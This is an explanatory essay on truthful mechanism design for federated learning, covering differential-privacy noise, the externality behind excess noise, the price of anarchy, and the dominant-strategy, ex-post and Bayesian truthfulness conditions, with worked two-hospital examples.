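# Truthful Mechanism Design for Federated Learning When Clients' Privacy Sensitivity Is Private Information

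## What does the server need to know, and why can it not see it?

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central computer, the parameter server ("the server"), which combines them and sends back an improved model. Google researchers introduced the term in 2016 with mobile phones in mind, and Google's Gboard keyboard learns from its users' typing this way. Hospitals and banks have since adopted the method because privacy law or commercial rivalry often stops them from pooling their records.

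The model updates that clients send can reveal the data behind them, so a client may add random noise to its updates. More noise protects that client better but makes the shared model worse for everybody. The right amount depends on how much each client minds losing privacy, which only the client knows. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested people who hold private information, suggests asking every client how sensitive it is and setting charges so that each client does best by answering honestly. *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification* (Hong and Duan, 2023) presents a scheme of this kind that works without checking how much noise a client actually adds.

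### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a typical round into five steps. The server selects some clients. It sends them a training program and the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each client runs the program on its own data and computes an update, either a new set of weights or a gradient (the direction in which to move each weight to reduce the model's error). The server collects the updates and combines them, in the simplest case by averaging. It then uses the result to update the shared model, and the next round starts. Training a model for phones typically takes between 500 and 10,000 rounds.

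Hong and Duan use a simpler version in which all N clients take part every time. Client i sends its model weights wᵢ, and the server computes the weighted sum ρ₁w₁ + … + ρ_N w_N, where ρᵢ is the weight it gives to client i. Setting every ρᵢ to 1/N gives the ordinary average.

### Why an update gives data away

A client computes its update from its records, and sometimes the calculation can be reversed. For example, some neural networks have a layer in which each neuron multiplies the input by weights, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result on if it is positive. For a single record that activates the neuron, the gradient with respect to the weights equals the record multiplied by the gradient with respect to the bias, so dividing the first gradient by the second gives the exact record.

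Real updates cover many records at once, so the division yields only a mixture of them. A server that cheats can get around this by choosing the weights it sends out so as to isolate one record at a time. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method to recover exact rows of tabular data from large batches, with a test that confirms each recovery is correct. In other attacks, which need no cheating, the attacker starts with made-up data, computes the update it would produce, and adjusts the data until that update matches the real one. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews these attacks, which now extend to large batches, leakage that builds up over several rounds, and text.

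It is less clear how much a client should worry. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested matching attacks on modern image classifiers and object detectors, with a server that follows the rules and only looks at what it receives. They judged reconstruction improbable in well-tuned modern systems, even when the update came from a single image. Their finding covers only images and excludes tampering servers and attackers who already have similar data.

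The mere possibility of a privacy leak can stop a project. In a Swedish pilot described by Valadi and colleagues, two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might expose patient information, and the providers did not extend the project. The regulator has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided someone properly assesses the risk. Two hospitals with similar data can therefore disagree in good faith about how much protection they need.

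### Noise and differential privacy

A client protects its privacy by adding a random number to each entry of its update before sending it. In the standard method, these numbers come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the client's noise level.

Differential privacy turns "protection" into something one can calculate. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a relatively mature technology that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed, though a lack of standards still hampers its use. The definition, as Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, state it, compares two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

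P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. A smaller ε means more privacy, so ε measures privacy loss.

The Gaussian mechanism links this guarantee to the noise level:

σ = cS/ε, with c at least √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

Here S is the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the update. If δ = 10⁻⁵ and S = 1, then c is about 4.84, and a client that wants ε = 0.5 must add noise with σ of about 9.7. Halving ε to 0.25 doubles σ to about 19.4.

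Balle and Wang show that the formula's proof covers only ε below 1. They also show that for large ε the noise a client needs falls no faster than 1/√ε, so the formula cannot be extended to weak privacy. Even for ε below 1, the formula gives more noise than necessary. Solving their exact condition for the same δ, S and ε = 0.5 gives σ of about 7.0 instead of 9.7, which is roughly half the variance. Hong and Duan nevertheless take cS/σ as a client's privacy loss at every noise level. More noise still means less privacy loss under this simplification, but the resulting numbers are not exact guarantees.

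The noise a client needs also depends on the number of rounds, because each round exposes the same data again. *JSAM* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026), a study of how to select and pay clients who care about privacy, uses the standard result that the noise needed per round grows with the square root of the number of rounds. To keep the same overall ε, a client that takes part in 100 rounds must add ten times as much noise per round as it would for one round. Hong and Duan drop the round number from their notation and analyse each round as if it stood alone.

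### Two ways to write down what privacy costs

Hong and Duan give each client a privacy-sensitivity type α between 0 and 1, and write the client's cost as

(1 − α) × model error + α × privacy loss, where privacy loss = cS/σ.

A client with α = 0 cares only about a good model and would add no noise, while a client with α = 1 cares only about privacy. A client's privacy loss depends on its own noise, but the model error is shared by all clients and depends on everyone's noise.

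Hong and Duan use the upper bound κΔ(1 + Δ/(2L_F)) for model error, where Δ measures the noise left in the combined update, κ reflects how far the initial model is from the best one, and L_F describes how sharply the slope of the training objective can change. The bound assumes a convex objective, one with a single valley, which holds for simple models but not in general for neural networks.

Many other papers express privacy cost in money. In Xu and colleagues' model, a client's privacy cost is cᵢ × εᵢ, where the type cᵢ is the client's price per unit of privacy loss (unrelated to the constant c in the noise formula). The client's gain is its payment minus that cost. This gain includes no benefit from the trained model, so the client would not take part without payment.

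The α form resembles the money form until the server adds a price to the cost. Dividing the cost by 1 − α shows that the client minimises error plus α/(1 − α) times privacy loss, so α/(1 − α) plays the part of cᵢ, measured in error instead of money. This ratio is 1/3 for α = 0.25 and 3 for α = 0.75, so the second client would accept nine times as much extra error for the same gain in privacy. Once there is a price, a client that reports a high α tells the server that it minds privacy loss more and a bad model less, whereas reporting a high cᵢ in the money form tells the server only that the client minds privacy loss more.

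The server aims to minimise the social cost, which is the sum of all clients' costs from error and privacy loss, excluding payments. (Hong and Duan measure the harm from selfish behaviour by the price of anarchy, the worst-case ratio of the social cost under selfishness to the lowest achievable one.) The noise level that the server wants from a client, its target noise, balances that client's own α against the sum of all clients' weights on error, (1 − α₁) + … + (1 − α_N). The server therefore needs to know every client's type to set the target for even one of them. It must then also get the clients to use their targets.

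### Hidden information and hidden action

The server can ask about a client's type but cannot check the answer, and it cannot see the noise the client actually adds after the rules are fixed. Economists call the first problem hidden information, because the type exists before anyone acts, and the second hidden action. An insurer has the same two problems with a driver, since it cannot know the driver's temperament when it sells the policy or watch the driving afterwards.

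A client can report its type honestly and then disobey by adding more noise than its target. It can also report a false type and then add exactly the noise that suits that report, in which case it appears to comply fully. The server therefore has to secure both honesty and obedience, since neither guarantees the other.

Much of the literature deals with only one of the two gaps. Xu and colleagues treat the type as private and expect clients to misreport it for higher compensation, but they assume that clients add the noise implied by the privacy level the server allocates. Their review of earlier work does mention "rogue" clients who add too much noise to protect themselves. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in the survey chapter *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, divide participants into obedient users, who follow the protocol even against their own interest, and rational users, who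 deviate when they benefit from doing so. They regard the obedient kind as unrealistic. Hong and Duan address both gaps, so their scheme is a useful test of the whole idea.

The server cannot read the noise level off the update, because it receives only the sum of the clean update and the noise and knows neither part. If one entry arrives as 3, it may be a clean value of 3 with no noise, or a clean value of 0.1 with a noise draw of 2.9. A single draw is also weak evidence about the distribution it came from. Even with σ = 9.7, about one draw in twelve lands between −1 and 1, where it could be mistaken for a draw from a client that added almost no noise.

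If the server knew how large the clean update was, it could estimate σ quite closely from the spread of the update's thousands or millions of entries. But the client computes the clean update on its own machine and usually clips its gradients there too (shrinking any that exceed a set length), so the server sees only the final update. A hospital with unusual patients will send an update that differs from the rest, and so will a hospital that adds a lot of noise. The server can measure how far an update is from the others and penalize the client for that distance, but it cannot prove what caused it.

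### The order of play

Hong and Duan model the interaction between the server and the clients as a two-stage game in which the server moves first and the clients second.

1. The server announces the rules: the number of rounds, how it will combine updates, and the formula for the price.
2. Each client reports a type, written α̂, which may differ from its true α.
3. Each client trains on its data, adds noise at a level of its own choosing, and sends the result.
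4. The server combines the updates and returns the shared model.
5. The server computes each client's price from the formula and charges it.

A client chooses its report and its noise knowing only how the other clients' types are distributed, for instance that half of all clients have α = 0.25. It must therefore compare its options by their average result. The server uses the reports to set the price and to decide how much weight each update gets, so a client's report can affect the client in several ways. A mechanism is truthful if no client gains by misreporting, although the exact definition varies between papers.

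The price is set ex post, after the clients have sent their updates. The formula is public from the start, but the amount depends on what all the clients report and send, so a client deciding how much noise to add can calculate only the expected price. Because the noise is random, an obedient client may draw unusually large numbers and pay more than a disobedient one. An auction that settles payments before training starts spares clients this risk, but it fixes the payment before there is any update to inspect, so it needs another way to control the noise.

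In practice, the server must also see each client's update separately to price each client separately. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that many federated systems use to reveal only the sum of the updates, would hide the figures that the price formula uses.

### Hospitals want the model; phone users mostly need paying

The appropriate cost model depends on who the clients are. In cross-silo learning, they are organisations such as hospitals and banks, while in cross-device learning they are phones and similar devices. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) describes cross-silo learning as having two to a hundred clients, all expected to stay for the entire training, and cross-device learning as having potentially millions.

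A hospital in a group of five uses the finished model itself. Its own noise noticeably affects the model's quality, so it has a reason to limit that noise, and the α form describes its position well. The model can also serve as the reward. In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025), organisations earn tokens according to the privacy level they choose and must spend tokens to get the updated model. That rule works only if the server can tell which level a client actually chose.

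One phone among millions has almost no effect on the model, and its owner gets the improved keyboard whether or not that phone helped. The model is therefore a weak inducement to accept a privacy loss knowingly, and money is a better one. The cᵢ × εᵢ form describes this situation. In practice, owners seldom face this choice. Avent and colleagues explain that operators design training on phones to be invisible to the user, and that a phone will probably take part only once in a given task. Asking its owner for a privacy type and then charging a price each round would fit such a system badly.

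Even among organisations, priced participation remains a proposal. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on cross-silo projects. All of them described projects that run on legal contracts, and every deployment had a single trusted coordinator. The members usually contribute similar amounts of data and share the final model, and they do not actively consider the formal incentive schemes in the academic literature. Although 21 interviews cannot represent every project, they support one premise of the theory, because clients did differ in their views on privacy, sometimes even within the same organisation. They also suggest that contracts have been enough so far because the members know and largely trust one another, and some add no noise at all. Where members do add noise,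 a contract can set a noise level and a penalty, but the coordinator still cannot see whether a client complied.

### Two hospitals

A small example makes the later arguments easier to check by hand. Two hospitals train a model together. Hospital 1 has α = 0.25 and cares mostly about accuracy; Hospital 2 has α = 0.75 and cares mostly about privacy. They add noise at levels σ₁ and σ₂, and the server averages their updates with equal weights. Each hospital's cost, before any payment, is

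(1 − α)(σ₁² + σ₂²) + α/σ,

where α and σ are that hospital's own type and noise level.

The formula is a simplified version of Hong and Duan's. It keeps the Δ² term in their error bound and drops the Δ term. When the server averages two updates equally, the remaining noise has variance Δ² = (σ₁² + σ₂²)/4. Setting the constants to 1, including the 1/4 and the product cS, leaves σ₁² + σ₂² for the error and 1/σ for the privacy loss. If both hospitals choose σ = 1, Hospital 1's cost is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 = 1.75, Hospital 2's is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.25, and the social cost is 3.

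With this simplification, each hospital's noise adds a separate term to the error, so the best choice for one hospital does not depend on what the other does, whereas under the full bound it does. Because the weights are equal, a hospital's report also cannot change how much its update counts. In Hong and Duan's scheme it can, because the server gives less weight to clients whose reported types imply more noise. In the example, a false report can therefore do harm only through the noise and the prices.

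## What goes wrong when each client chooses its own noise?

A client that adds noise keeps all of the privacy benefit, but the damage to the shared model affects every client, including those that added almost no noise. Economists call this kind of side effect an externality, like the harm to towns downstream when a factory dumps waste in a river. A client deciding alone weighs its privacy against only its own part of the damage, so it adds more noise than is good for the group.

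### Selfish noise and optimal noise

The two hospitals show how much more. Each one chooses its own σ to minimise (1 − α)(σ₁² + σ₂²) + α/σ. The minimum lies where a little more noise would cost the hospital exactly as much in error as it would gain in privacy:

2(1 − α)σ = α/σ², which gives σ³ = α / (2(1 − α)).

The other hospital's noise does not appear in this condition, so each hospital has one best choice whatever the other does. Hospital 1 (α = 0.25) chooses σ = 0.55, and Hospital 2 (α = 0.75) chooses σ = 1.14.

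A planner who wanted the lowest social cost would add the two costs together. The hospitals' weights on error, 0.75 and 0.25, sum to 1, so the total is σ₁² + σ₂² + 0.25/σ₁ + 0.75/σ₂. The condition for the minimum becomes

2σ = α/σ², which gives σ³ = α/2.

| | Selfish noise | Optimal noise | Cost with selfish noise | Cost with optimal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.66 | 1.08 |
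| Hospital 2 | 1.14 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| Both | | | 2.72 | 2.31 |

Selfish behaviour raises the social cost about 18% above the optimum. The two conditions differ only in the weight on error. A selfish hospital uses its own weight, while the planner uses the sum of the weights. Hospital 1 therefore considers three quarters of the damage its noise does and adds 1.10 times the optimal noise, while Hospital 2 considers only one quarter and adds 1.59 times the optimal noise.

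The more sensitive hospital overshoots more because, in the α form, a client that cares more about privacy also cares less about the model's accuracy. If both hospitals valued accuracy equally and differed only in how much they valued privacy (1/3 and 3, the ratios α/(1 − α)), both would overshoot by the same factor, 1.26, and the best noise for Hospital 2 would be 0.91 instead of 0.72. The hospitals add too much noise under either cost model, but the server's target depends on which one is right.

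### The sensitive hospital loses from the optimum

Moving to the optimum lowers Hospital 1's cost by 0.59 but raises Hospital 2's by 0.17. Hospital 2 gives up a good deal of privacy, and it cares so little about accuracy that a model with less than half the error does not make up for the loss. It would therefore have reason to refuse if the server imposed the optimal noise.

The total cost still falls by 0.41, so Hospital 1 can pay Hospital 2 anything between 0.17 and 0.59 and leave both better off. This assumes, as Hong and Duan do, that payments count in the same units as the costs. Compensation is necessary only because the hospitals differ. If both had α = 0.5, each one's cost would fall from 1.26 to 1.19 without any payment.

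A promise would not be enough to enforce the agreement. After agreeing to σ = 0.72, Hospital 2 could return to 1.14 and cut its cost by 0.19, and Hospital 1 could not prove that it had done so. The standard remedy for an externality is to charge each party for the harm it does to others, but the server cannot see the noise it would have to charge for. The right compensation also depends on Hospital 2's type, its privacy sensitivity, which Hospital 2 would then have a motive to exaggerate.

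### The price of anarchy

For the two hospitals, the ratio of selfish to optimal social cost is 2.72/2.31, or 1.18. The price of anarchy is the largest value this ratio can take over all types, numbers of clients and other model parameters. Hong and Duan state in Proposition 3 that it is infinite, even when the server knows every client's type.

The proof is in an online supplement, but a simple case shows why the result is plausible. Suppose N clients are identical and the server gives their updates equal weight. The noise left in the average is then √(σ₁² + … + σ_N²)/N. This time the error term is proportional to that quantity (the Δ term of the error bound, which matters most when the noise is small) instead of to its square. Each client minimises

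A · √(σ₁² + … + σ_N²)/N + B/σ,

where A and B collect the constants for error and privacy.

1. A selfish client treats the others' noise as given. Its condition is Aσ/(N√(σ₁² + … + σ_N²)) = B/σ². Since all clients end up with the same σ, the square root equals σ√N, and σ² = (B/A) · N^(3/2).
2. If the clients choose a common σ together, each one's cost is Aσ/√N + B/σ, and the minimum is at σ² = (B/A) · N^(1/2).
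3. Selfish noise is therefore √N times the optimal noise.
4. At the optimum, the error and privacy parts of the cost are equal. With selfish noise the error part is √N times larger and the privacy part √N times smaller, so the ratio of the costs is (√N + 1/√N)/2.

The ratio is 1.34 for 5 clients, 1.74 for 10 and 5.05 for 100, and it has no upper limit. If we keep the squared term instead, as in the two-hospital example, the ratio is (N^(2/3) + 2N^(−1/3))/3, which is 7.3 for 100 clients, so the conclusion holds with either term.

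Although the price of anarchy is infinite, the ratio is finite for every group, and it is modest for a handful of similar hospitals. A consortium of five might reasonably accept a loss of about a third if recovering it meant spending heavily on a pricing system.

Differences between clients also raise the ratio, even in a small group. In the two-hospital example, it is 1.06 when both have α = 0.5, 1.18 for the pair 0.25 and 0.75, and 2.49 for the pair 0.05 and 0.95. As the types move towards 0 and 1, the ratio grows without limit, because a hospital that cares only about privacy adds enough noise to overwhelm the other's model. In Hong and Duan's simulations without prices, with types drawn around an average of 0.5, the social cost also rose substantially as the types became more spread out. Their server limits the damage by giving noisy clients less weight, but this causes other problems.

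### More clients can mean a worse model

The argument predates federated learning. In *Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game*, Ioannidis and Loiseau (2013) studied people who each hold one private number, such as a medical test result, and add noise before giving it to an analyst. Everyone benefits from an accurate estimate, so each person chooses the noise variance that minimises their own privacy cost plus the error of the analyst's estimate. Ioannidis and Loiseau compare this to paying for public goods, such as street lighting, which people can enjoy without contributing.

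They showed that selfish people in this game end up jointly minimising the sum of everyone's privacy costs plus the estimation error, counted once. The group's social cost includes that error n times, once for each person it affects, which is why the problem gets worse as the group grows.

Ioannidis and Loiseau's game also has trivial equilibria, in which too few people reveal anything for the analyst to fit a model. (In an equilibrium, no one gains by changing only their own choice.) Comparing the worst equilibrium with the optimum is therefore uninformative, so they used the price of stability, which compares the best equilibrium with the optimum.

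*Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources* (Roussillon, Gast and colleagues, 2021) studies how the estimate's error changes as participants join. The variance of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n with honest data, but more slowly with strategic participants, because each one contributes less as the group grows. If the cost of revealing data rises linearly with its precision (the inverse of the noise variance), the variance does not shrink to zero. In that case, doubling the number of identical participants makes each one reveal half as much, so the analyst learns nothing more.

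Roussillon and colleagues say that their model suits federated learning, but they assume that each further unit of precision burdens a participant at least as much as the one before. Hong and Duan's privacy loss, cS/σ, is proportional to the square root of the precision, so each further unit adds less loss. With N identical clients, this makes the effect of selfish behaviour even worse, and the noise left in the average grows as N^(1/4). A hundred selfish clients would get a model with 1.8 times as much noise error as ten would, whereas at the optimum the noise error would fall by the same factor. The calculation leaves out the benefit of the extra data that new clients bring, so a real group could still gain from growing.

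In a large group, a client may not notice the effect of its own noise. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, which proposes the token scheme mentioned earlier, assumes that the model's value to a client does not change if that client alone adds less noise, so only the tokens give it a reason to do so. The paper nevertheless assumes that clients declare their noise honestly, partly on the ground that a false declaration would lower the model's accuracy, but this argument is weak if one client's noise hardly affects accuracy.

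The selfish outcome is also harder to calculate for a large group of differing clients than for identical ones, since each client's best choice depends on what all the others do. In *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning*, Zhao and Chen (2026) simplify the problem by letting each client respond only to the population's average choice, an approach known as a mean-field game. They prove that an equilibrium exists when clients choose from a finite list of privacy settings. Their experiments are little help in judging how well such an equilibrium would work in practice, because the model reached 9.4% accuracy on a standard task of recognising ten handwritten digits, about what guessing would achieve.

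### Holding back data instead of adding noise

Clients can also protect themselves by training on fewer records. *Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2022) models organisations that share the profit from a jointly trained model and each decide how many of their data points to use. An organisation's payoff is its share of the profit minus a privacy cost, which rises with the number of points it uses and with its privacy sensitivity. The paper proves that an organisation with higher sensitivity never contributes more at equilibrium, and it would usually be expected to contribute less.

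The sharing rule creates the same externality here. Under equal shares, an organisation that adds data bears the whole privacy cost but receives one Nth of the extra profit. Huang and colleagues compared this with rules that reward contribution. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, the most accurate models tended to come from a rule that bases each organisation's share on how much accuracy would drop without it. But they assume the server knows how much data each client uses, which is easier to observe than noise only if clients report it honestly.

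Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) later found, in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, that even the best equilibrium can be bad. Their clients each want a model that is accurate enough on their own kind of data, using as few samples as possible. In one example, Alice almost always draws one kind of record and Bob another, but both need a model that handles the two kinds. If each contributes one record, they will probably have everything they need. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice must keep sampling until she draws a record of Bob's kind. If that happens once in fifty draws, she needs about fifty records on average instead of one. This is an equilibrium because Bob already has what he wants and Alice cannot stop earlier without missing her target.

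Alice and Bob could avoid this outcome by agreeing on the equilibrium in which each contributes one record. But Procaccia and colleagues construct cases in which even the best equilibrium requires more records in total than full cooperation would. The ratio between the two totals grows without limit as clients demand more accuracy, though only in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the error rate that clients will tolerate. The result concerns samples and a pass-or-fail accuracy target, so it does not carry over directly to noise, which a client can adjust in many small steps. Still, it means that a server cannot count on good communication among clients to solve the problem.

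### Choosing the clients who add less noise

In large systems the server usually picks only some clients for each round, and it could use that choice to discourage noise. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (Yuan and Wang, 2024) compares random selection with a rule that makes a client's chance of selection proportional to its privacy budget ρ, where a larger ρ means less noise. A selected client receives a reward of R per unit of ρ and bears a privacy cost of φρ², where φ is its sensitivity.

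Yuan and Wang report an arbitrarily large price of anarchy for random selection and a bounded one for their rule. Both results need caution because the welfare measure, the sum of clients' rewards minus their privacy costs (Rρ − φρ² for each client), leaves out the model's error. Each client's term then depends only on its own budget, so the measure omits the externality. The socially best budget is R/(2φ), and apart from a cost of adjusting its budget between rounds, a client that maximised its own reward minus its privacy cost would choose the same one. The price of anarchy becomes arbitrarily large because Yuan and Wang assume that selfish clients drop to the lowest permitted budget, and then let that minimum approach zero.

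The bound for their own rule assumes the opposite, that clients competing for selection choose the highest permitted budget, and it holds as that maximum goes to infinity. But at very high budgets the privacy cost exceeds the reward. With R = 1 and φ = 0.5, the best budget is 1, which gives a welfare of 0.5 per client. At a budget of 12, the upper limit in their experiments, welfare is 12 − 72 = −60. Their bound for this case is 1, which would mean no loss.

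The experiments support the rule better than the theorem does. Across six image datasets, Yuan and Wang found that welfare under their rule stayed close to the social optimum, while welfare under random selection fell significantly short. On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the clients taking part in each round and data spread evenly among them, their scheme reached 62.2% accuracy against 56.3% for random selection. But the server has to know each client's budget to apply the rule, and a client that overstated its budget would gain a better chance of selection and a larger reward.

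### When one client's noise protects another

In the cases so far, noise has harmed everyone except the client that adds it, but it can also protect others when clients hold information about one another. For example, two hospitals may treat members of the same family, and friends on a social network reveal things about each other. *Multi-Hop Privacy Propagation for Differentially Private Federated Learning in Social Networks* (2025) models a client's privacy loss as depending partly on the privacy choices of the people it is connected to. It compares the price of anarchy when clients ignore this outside risk with the price of anarchy when they take it into account.

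In that case, a client that adds little noise improves the model but also exposes its neighbours, so selfish clients may add too much or too little noise, depending on which effect is stronger. Hong and Duan's cost function has no term for the exposure of neighbours, so a target derived from it would be too low where clients' records overlap heavily.

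## What exactly does "truthful" mean?

To correct the excess noise, the server needs a truthful, or incentive-compatible, mechanism, in which no client gains by misreporting its type. Papers differ on what a client must know about the others, whether the client compares average or actual results, and whether it may change its noise when it changes its report. A scheme that is truthful in one sense may therefore still let clients gain by lying in another.

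### Dominant-strategy, ex-post and Bayesian

Suppose for now that a client's only choice is what to report, and that the server can make clients add whatever noise it assigns. Let Cᵢ(α̂ᵢ, α̂₋ᵢ; α) be client i's total cost, including its price, where α̂ᵢ is the client's own report, α̂₋ᵢ is the other clients' reports, and α is the list of all clients' true types.

A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if honesty is best whatever the others report:

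Cᵢ(αᵢ, α̂₋ᵢ; α) ≤ Cᵢ(α̂ᵢ, α̂₋ᵢ; α) for every α, α̂ᵢ and α̂₋ᵢ.

It is ex-post incentive compatible if honesty is best whenever the others are honest, whatever their types turn out to be:

Cᵢ(αᵢ, α₋ᵢ; α) ≤ Cᵢ(α̂ᵢ, α₋ᵢ; α) for every α and α̂ᵢ.

It is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty is best on average, when the others are honest and the client knows only how likely each of their types is:

E[Cᵢ(αᵢ, α₋ᵢ; α)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(α̂ᵢ, α₋ᵢ; α)] for every αᵢ and α̂ᵢ,

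where E is the average over the other clients' types α₋ᵢ.

The dominant-strategy condition implies the ex-post one, because honest reports are among the reports that the other clients might send. The ex-post condition implies the Bayesian one, because an inequality that holds in every case also holds on average.

Under the dominant-strategy condition, a client doesn't need to assume anything about the other clients. Under the ex-post condition, it must expect them to be honest but doesn't need to know their types. Under the Bayesian condition, it must also know the correct probabilities of their types. The server must know these too, because the prices it sets work only for those probabilities. Five hospitals starting their first joint project would have little basis for estimating them.

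### A price that is right only on average

The following game is Bayesian truthful but not ex-post truthful. Two hospitals are each independently sensitive or insensitive, with equal probability. Permission to add extra noise is worth 3 to a sensitive hospital and 1 to an insensitive one. The server gives permission to any hospital that reports being sensitive. It charges that hospital 4 if the other also reports being sensitive, and nothing otherwise.

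If the other hospital is honest, permission costs 2 on average. A sensitive hospital gains 3 − 2 = 1 by asking for it, and an insensitive hospital would lose 1, so both do best by being honest.

Now suppose that a hospital learns the other hospital's type before it reports its own. If the other is insensitive, permission is free, and an insensitive hospital gains 1 by claiming to be sensitive. If the other is sensitive, permission costs 4, and a sensitive hospital saves 1 by claiming to be insensitive. We call this the fluctuating-price game.

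Whether honesty is best in this game also depends on what each hospital believes about the other. If each thinks the other is sensitive with probability q, the expected price is 4q. Honesty is best only when that price is between 1 and 3, so q must be between 0.25 and 0.75. With q = 0.2, the expected price is 0.8, and every hospital would claim to be sensitive.

### Honest only if the others are

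A small change gives a game that is ex-post truthful but not dominant-strategy truthful. Suppose the two hospitals share many patients, and a hospital is sensitive when it knows of diagnoses that would make a leak dangerous. Permission is then worth 2 more to each hospital if the other is truly sensitive. The server charges 4 for permission if the other hospital reports being sensitive and 2 otherwise.

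When the other hospital is honest, the price and the value rise by 2 in the same cases. Permission always gives a sensitive hospital a gain of 1 and would always give an insensitive one a loss of 1, so neither has a reason to lie even if it knows the other's type.

But if the other hospital is sensitive but claims not to be, the price falls to 2. An insensitive hospital still values permission at 3, so it now gains 1 by lying.

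The ex-post and dominant-strategy conditions differ only when one client's cost depends on another client's true type. In Xu and colleagues' money model, other clients affect a client only through their reports, which help set its privacy budget and payment. Any report another client could send is also the honest report of some type, so the two conditions coincide.

In Hong and Duan's model, each client is also harmed by the model error, which depends on the noise the other clients actually add. A dominant-strategy guarantee would therefore have to hold even when other clients report one type and add the noise of another.

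### Almost truthful, and two meanings of ε

Many schemes guarantee only that a client can gain very little by lying. The approximate Bayesian condition, for instance, is

E[Cᵢ(αᵢ, α₋ᵢ; α)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(α̂ᵢ, α₋ᵢ; α)] + ε_IC.

The same allowance gives approximate versions of the other two conditions. The fluctuating-price game is exactly truthful in the Bayesian sense and approximately truthful in the ex-post sense, with ε_IC = 1 because 1 is the most a hospital can gain by lying once it knows the other's type.

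Authors usually write plain ε for this allowance, but it is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. The incentive ε is an amount of cost or money, whereas the privacy ε is a number without a unit. *Privacy as Commodity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both. It studies a market in which clients sell their privacy budgets εᵢ, and it writes ε_N for the most a client could gain by departing from an approximate equilibrium. This ε_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√(N − 1), so quadrupling the number of clients roughly halves it.

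Whether an incentive ε is small depends on how much a client can save by deviating. In the earlier two-hospital example, Hospital 2 saved 0.19 by switching from the optimal noise to its selfish choice, so a guarantee with ε_IC = 0.2 would permit the switch the server wants to prevent. Even ε_IC = 0.01 would permit Hospital 1 to add 10% too much noise, which saves it only 0.006. The period the guarantee covers also matters, because an allowance of 0.01 per round could add up to 5 over 500 rounds.

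### Lying and then choosing the noise to suit

The definitions so far assume that the client decides only what to report. In federated learning, the client also chooses how much noise to add, so it can misreport and change its noise together, which is called a double deviation. A double deviation may benefit the client even when misreporting alone would not.

Hospital 2 has α = 0.75. Suppose that the server can charge, on average, a rate times σ². A hospital that reports 0.75 pays 0.25σ², and one that reports 0.25 pays 0.75σ² but receives a bonus of 0.40. At these prices, an honest hospital would choose σ = 0.91 if its α is 0.75 and σ = 0.44 if its α is 0.25, so we use those values as the targets. The costs below leave out the error from the other hospital's noise, which is the same in every row.

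| Hospital 2's report | Its noise | Its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (true) | 0.91, the target | 1.24 |
| 0.75 (true) | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 (false) | 0.91, as if honest | 1.25 |
| 0.25 (false) | 0.44, the target for that report | 1.51 |
| 0.25 (false) | 0.72 | 1.16 |

If Hospital 2 reports honestly, it does best to obey. If it lies and keeps its noise at 0.91, it loses slightly, and if it lies and obeys the target for its false report, it loses a lot. But if it lies and chooses its best noise level under the new prices, it saves 0.08. A server that checked honesty and obedience separately would miss this gain.

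Whether this happens depends on the size of the bonus. With the noise fixed at 0.91, Hospital 2 prefers to report honestly for any bonus up to 0.41. When it can adjust its noise, the limit falls to 0.32.

The economist Roger Myerson published the general condition for such problems in 1982. Participants report their types in confidence, the organiser recommends an action to each, and being both honest and obedient must be an equilibrium. Add the client's actual noise s to its cost, and write σᵢ* for its target noise. The Bayesian form of the condition is then

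E[Cᵢ(αᵢ, σᵢ*; α)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(α̂ᵢ, s; α)] for every report α̂ᵢ and every noise level s.

The left side is the cost to a client that is honest and obedient. The right side allows any combination of report and noise, so the condition covers every double deviation. If the server tells each client its target before training, the client can also base s on what that target reveals about the others' reports.

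### Faithfulness

Computer scientists call a similar idea "faithfulness". Shneidman, Parkes and Massoulie (2004), in *Faithfulness in internet algorithms*, describe it as robustness to manipulation in what participants do as well as in what they reveal.

Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, give the example of a network that has to pick its most powerful computer for a heavy task. An owner who wants to keep that computer free can understate its power or alter the program that makes the choice.

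They divide the behaviour a designer wants into revealing information, passing on messages and computing. Deviating in revealing information can achieve no more than a false report would, but deviating in computing can produce an outcome that no report could. Hospital 2's best lie is a deviation in computing, because a hospital that followed the rules would use noise of 0.91 or 0.44, never 0.72. Message passing is less of a concern in federated learning because clients normally deal directly with the server.

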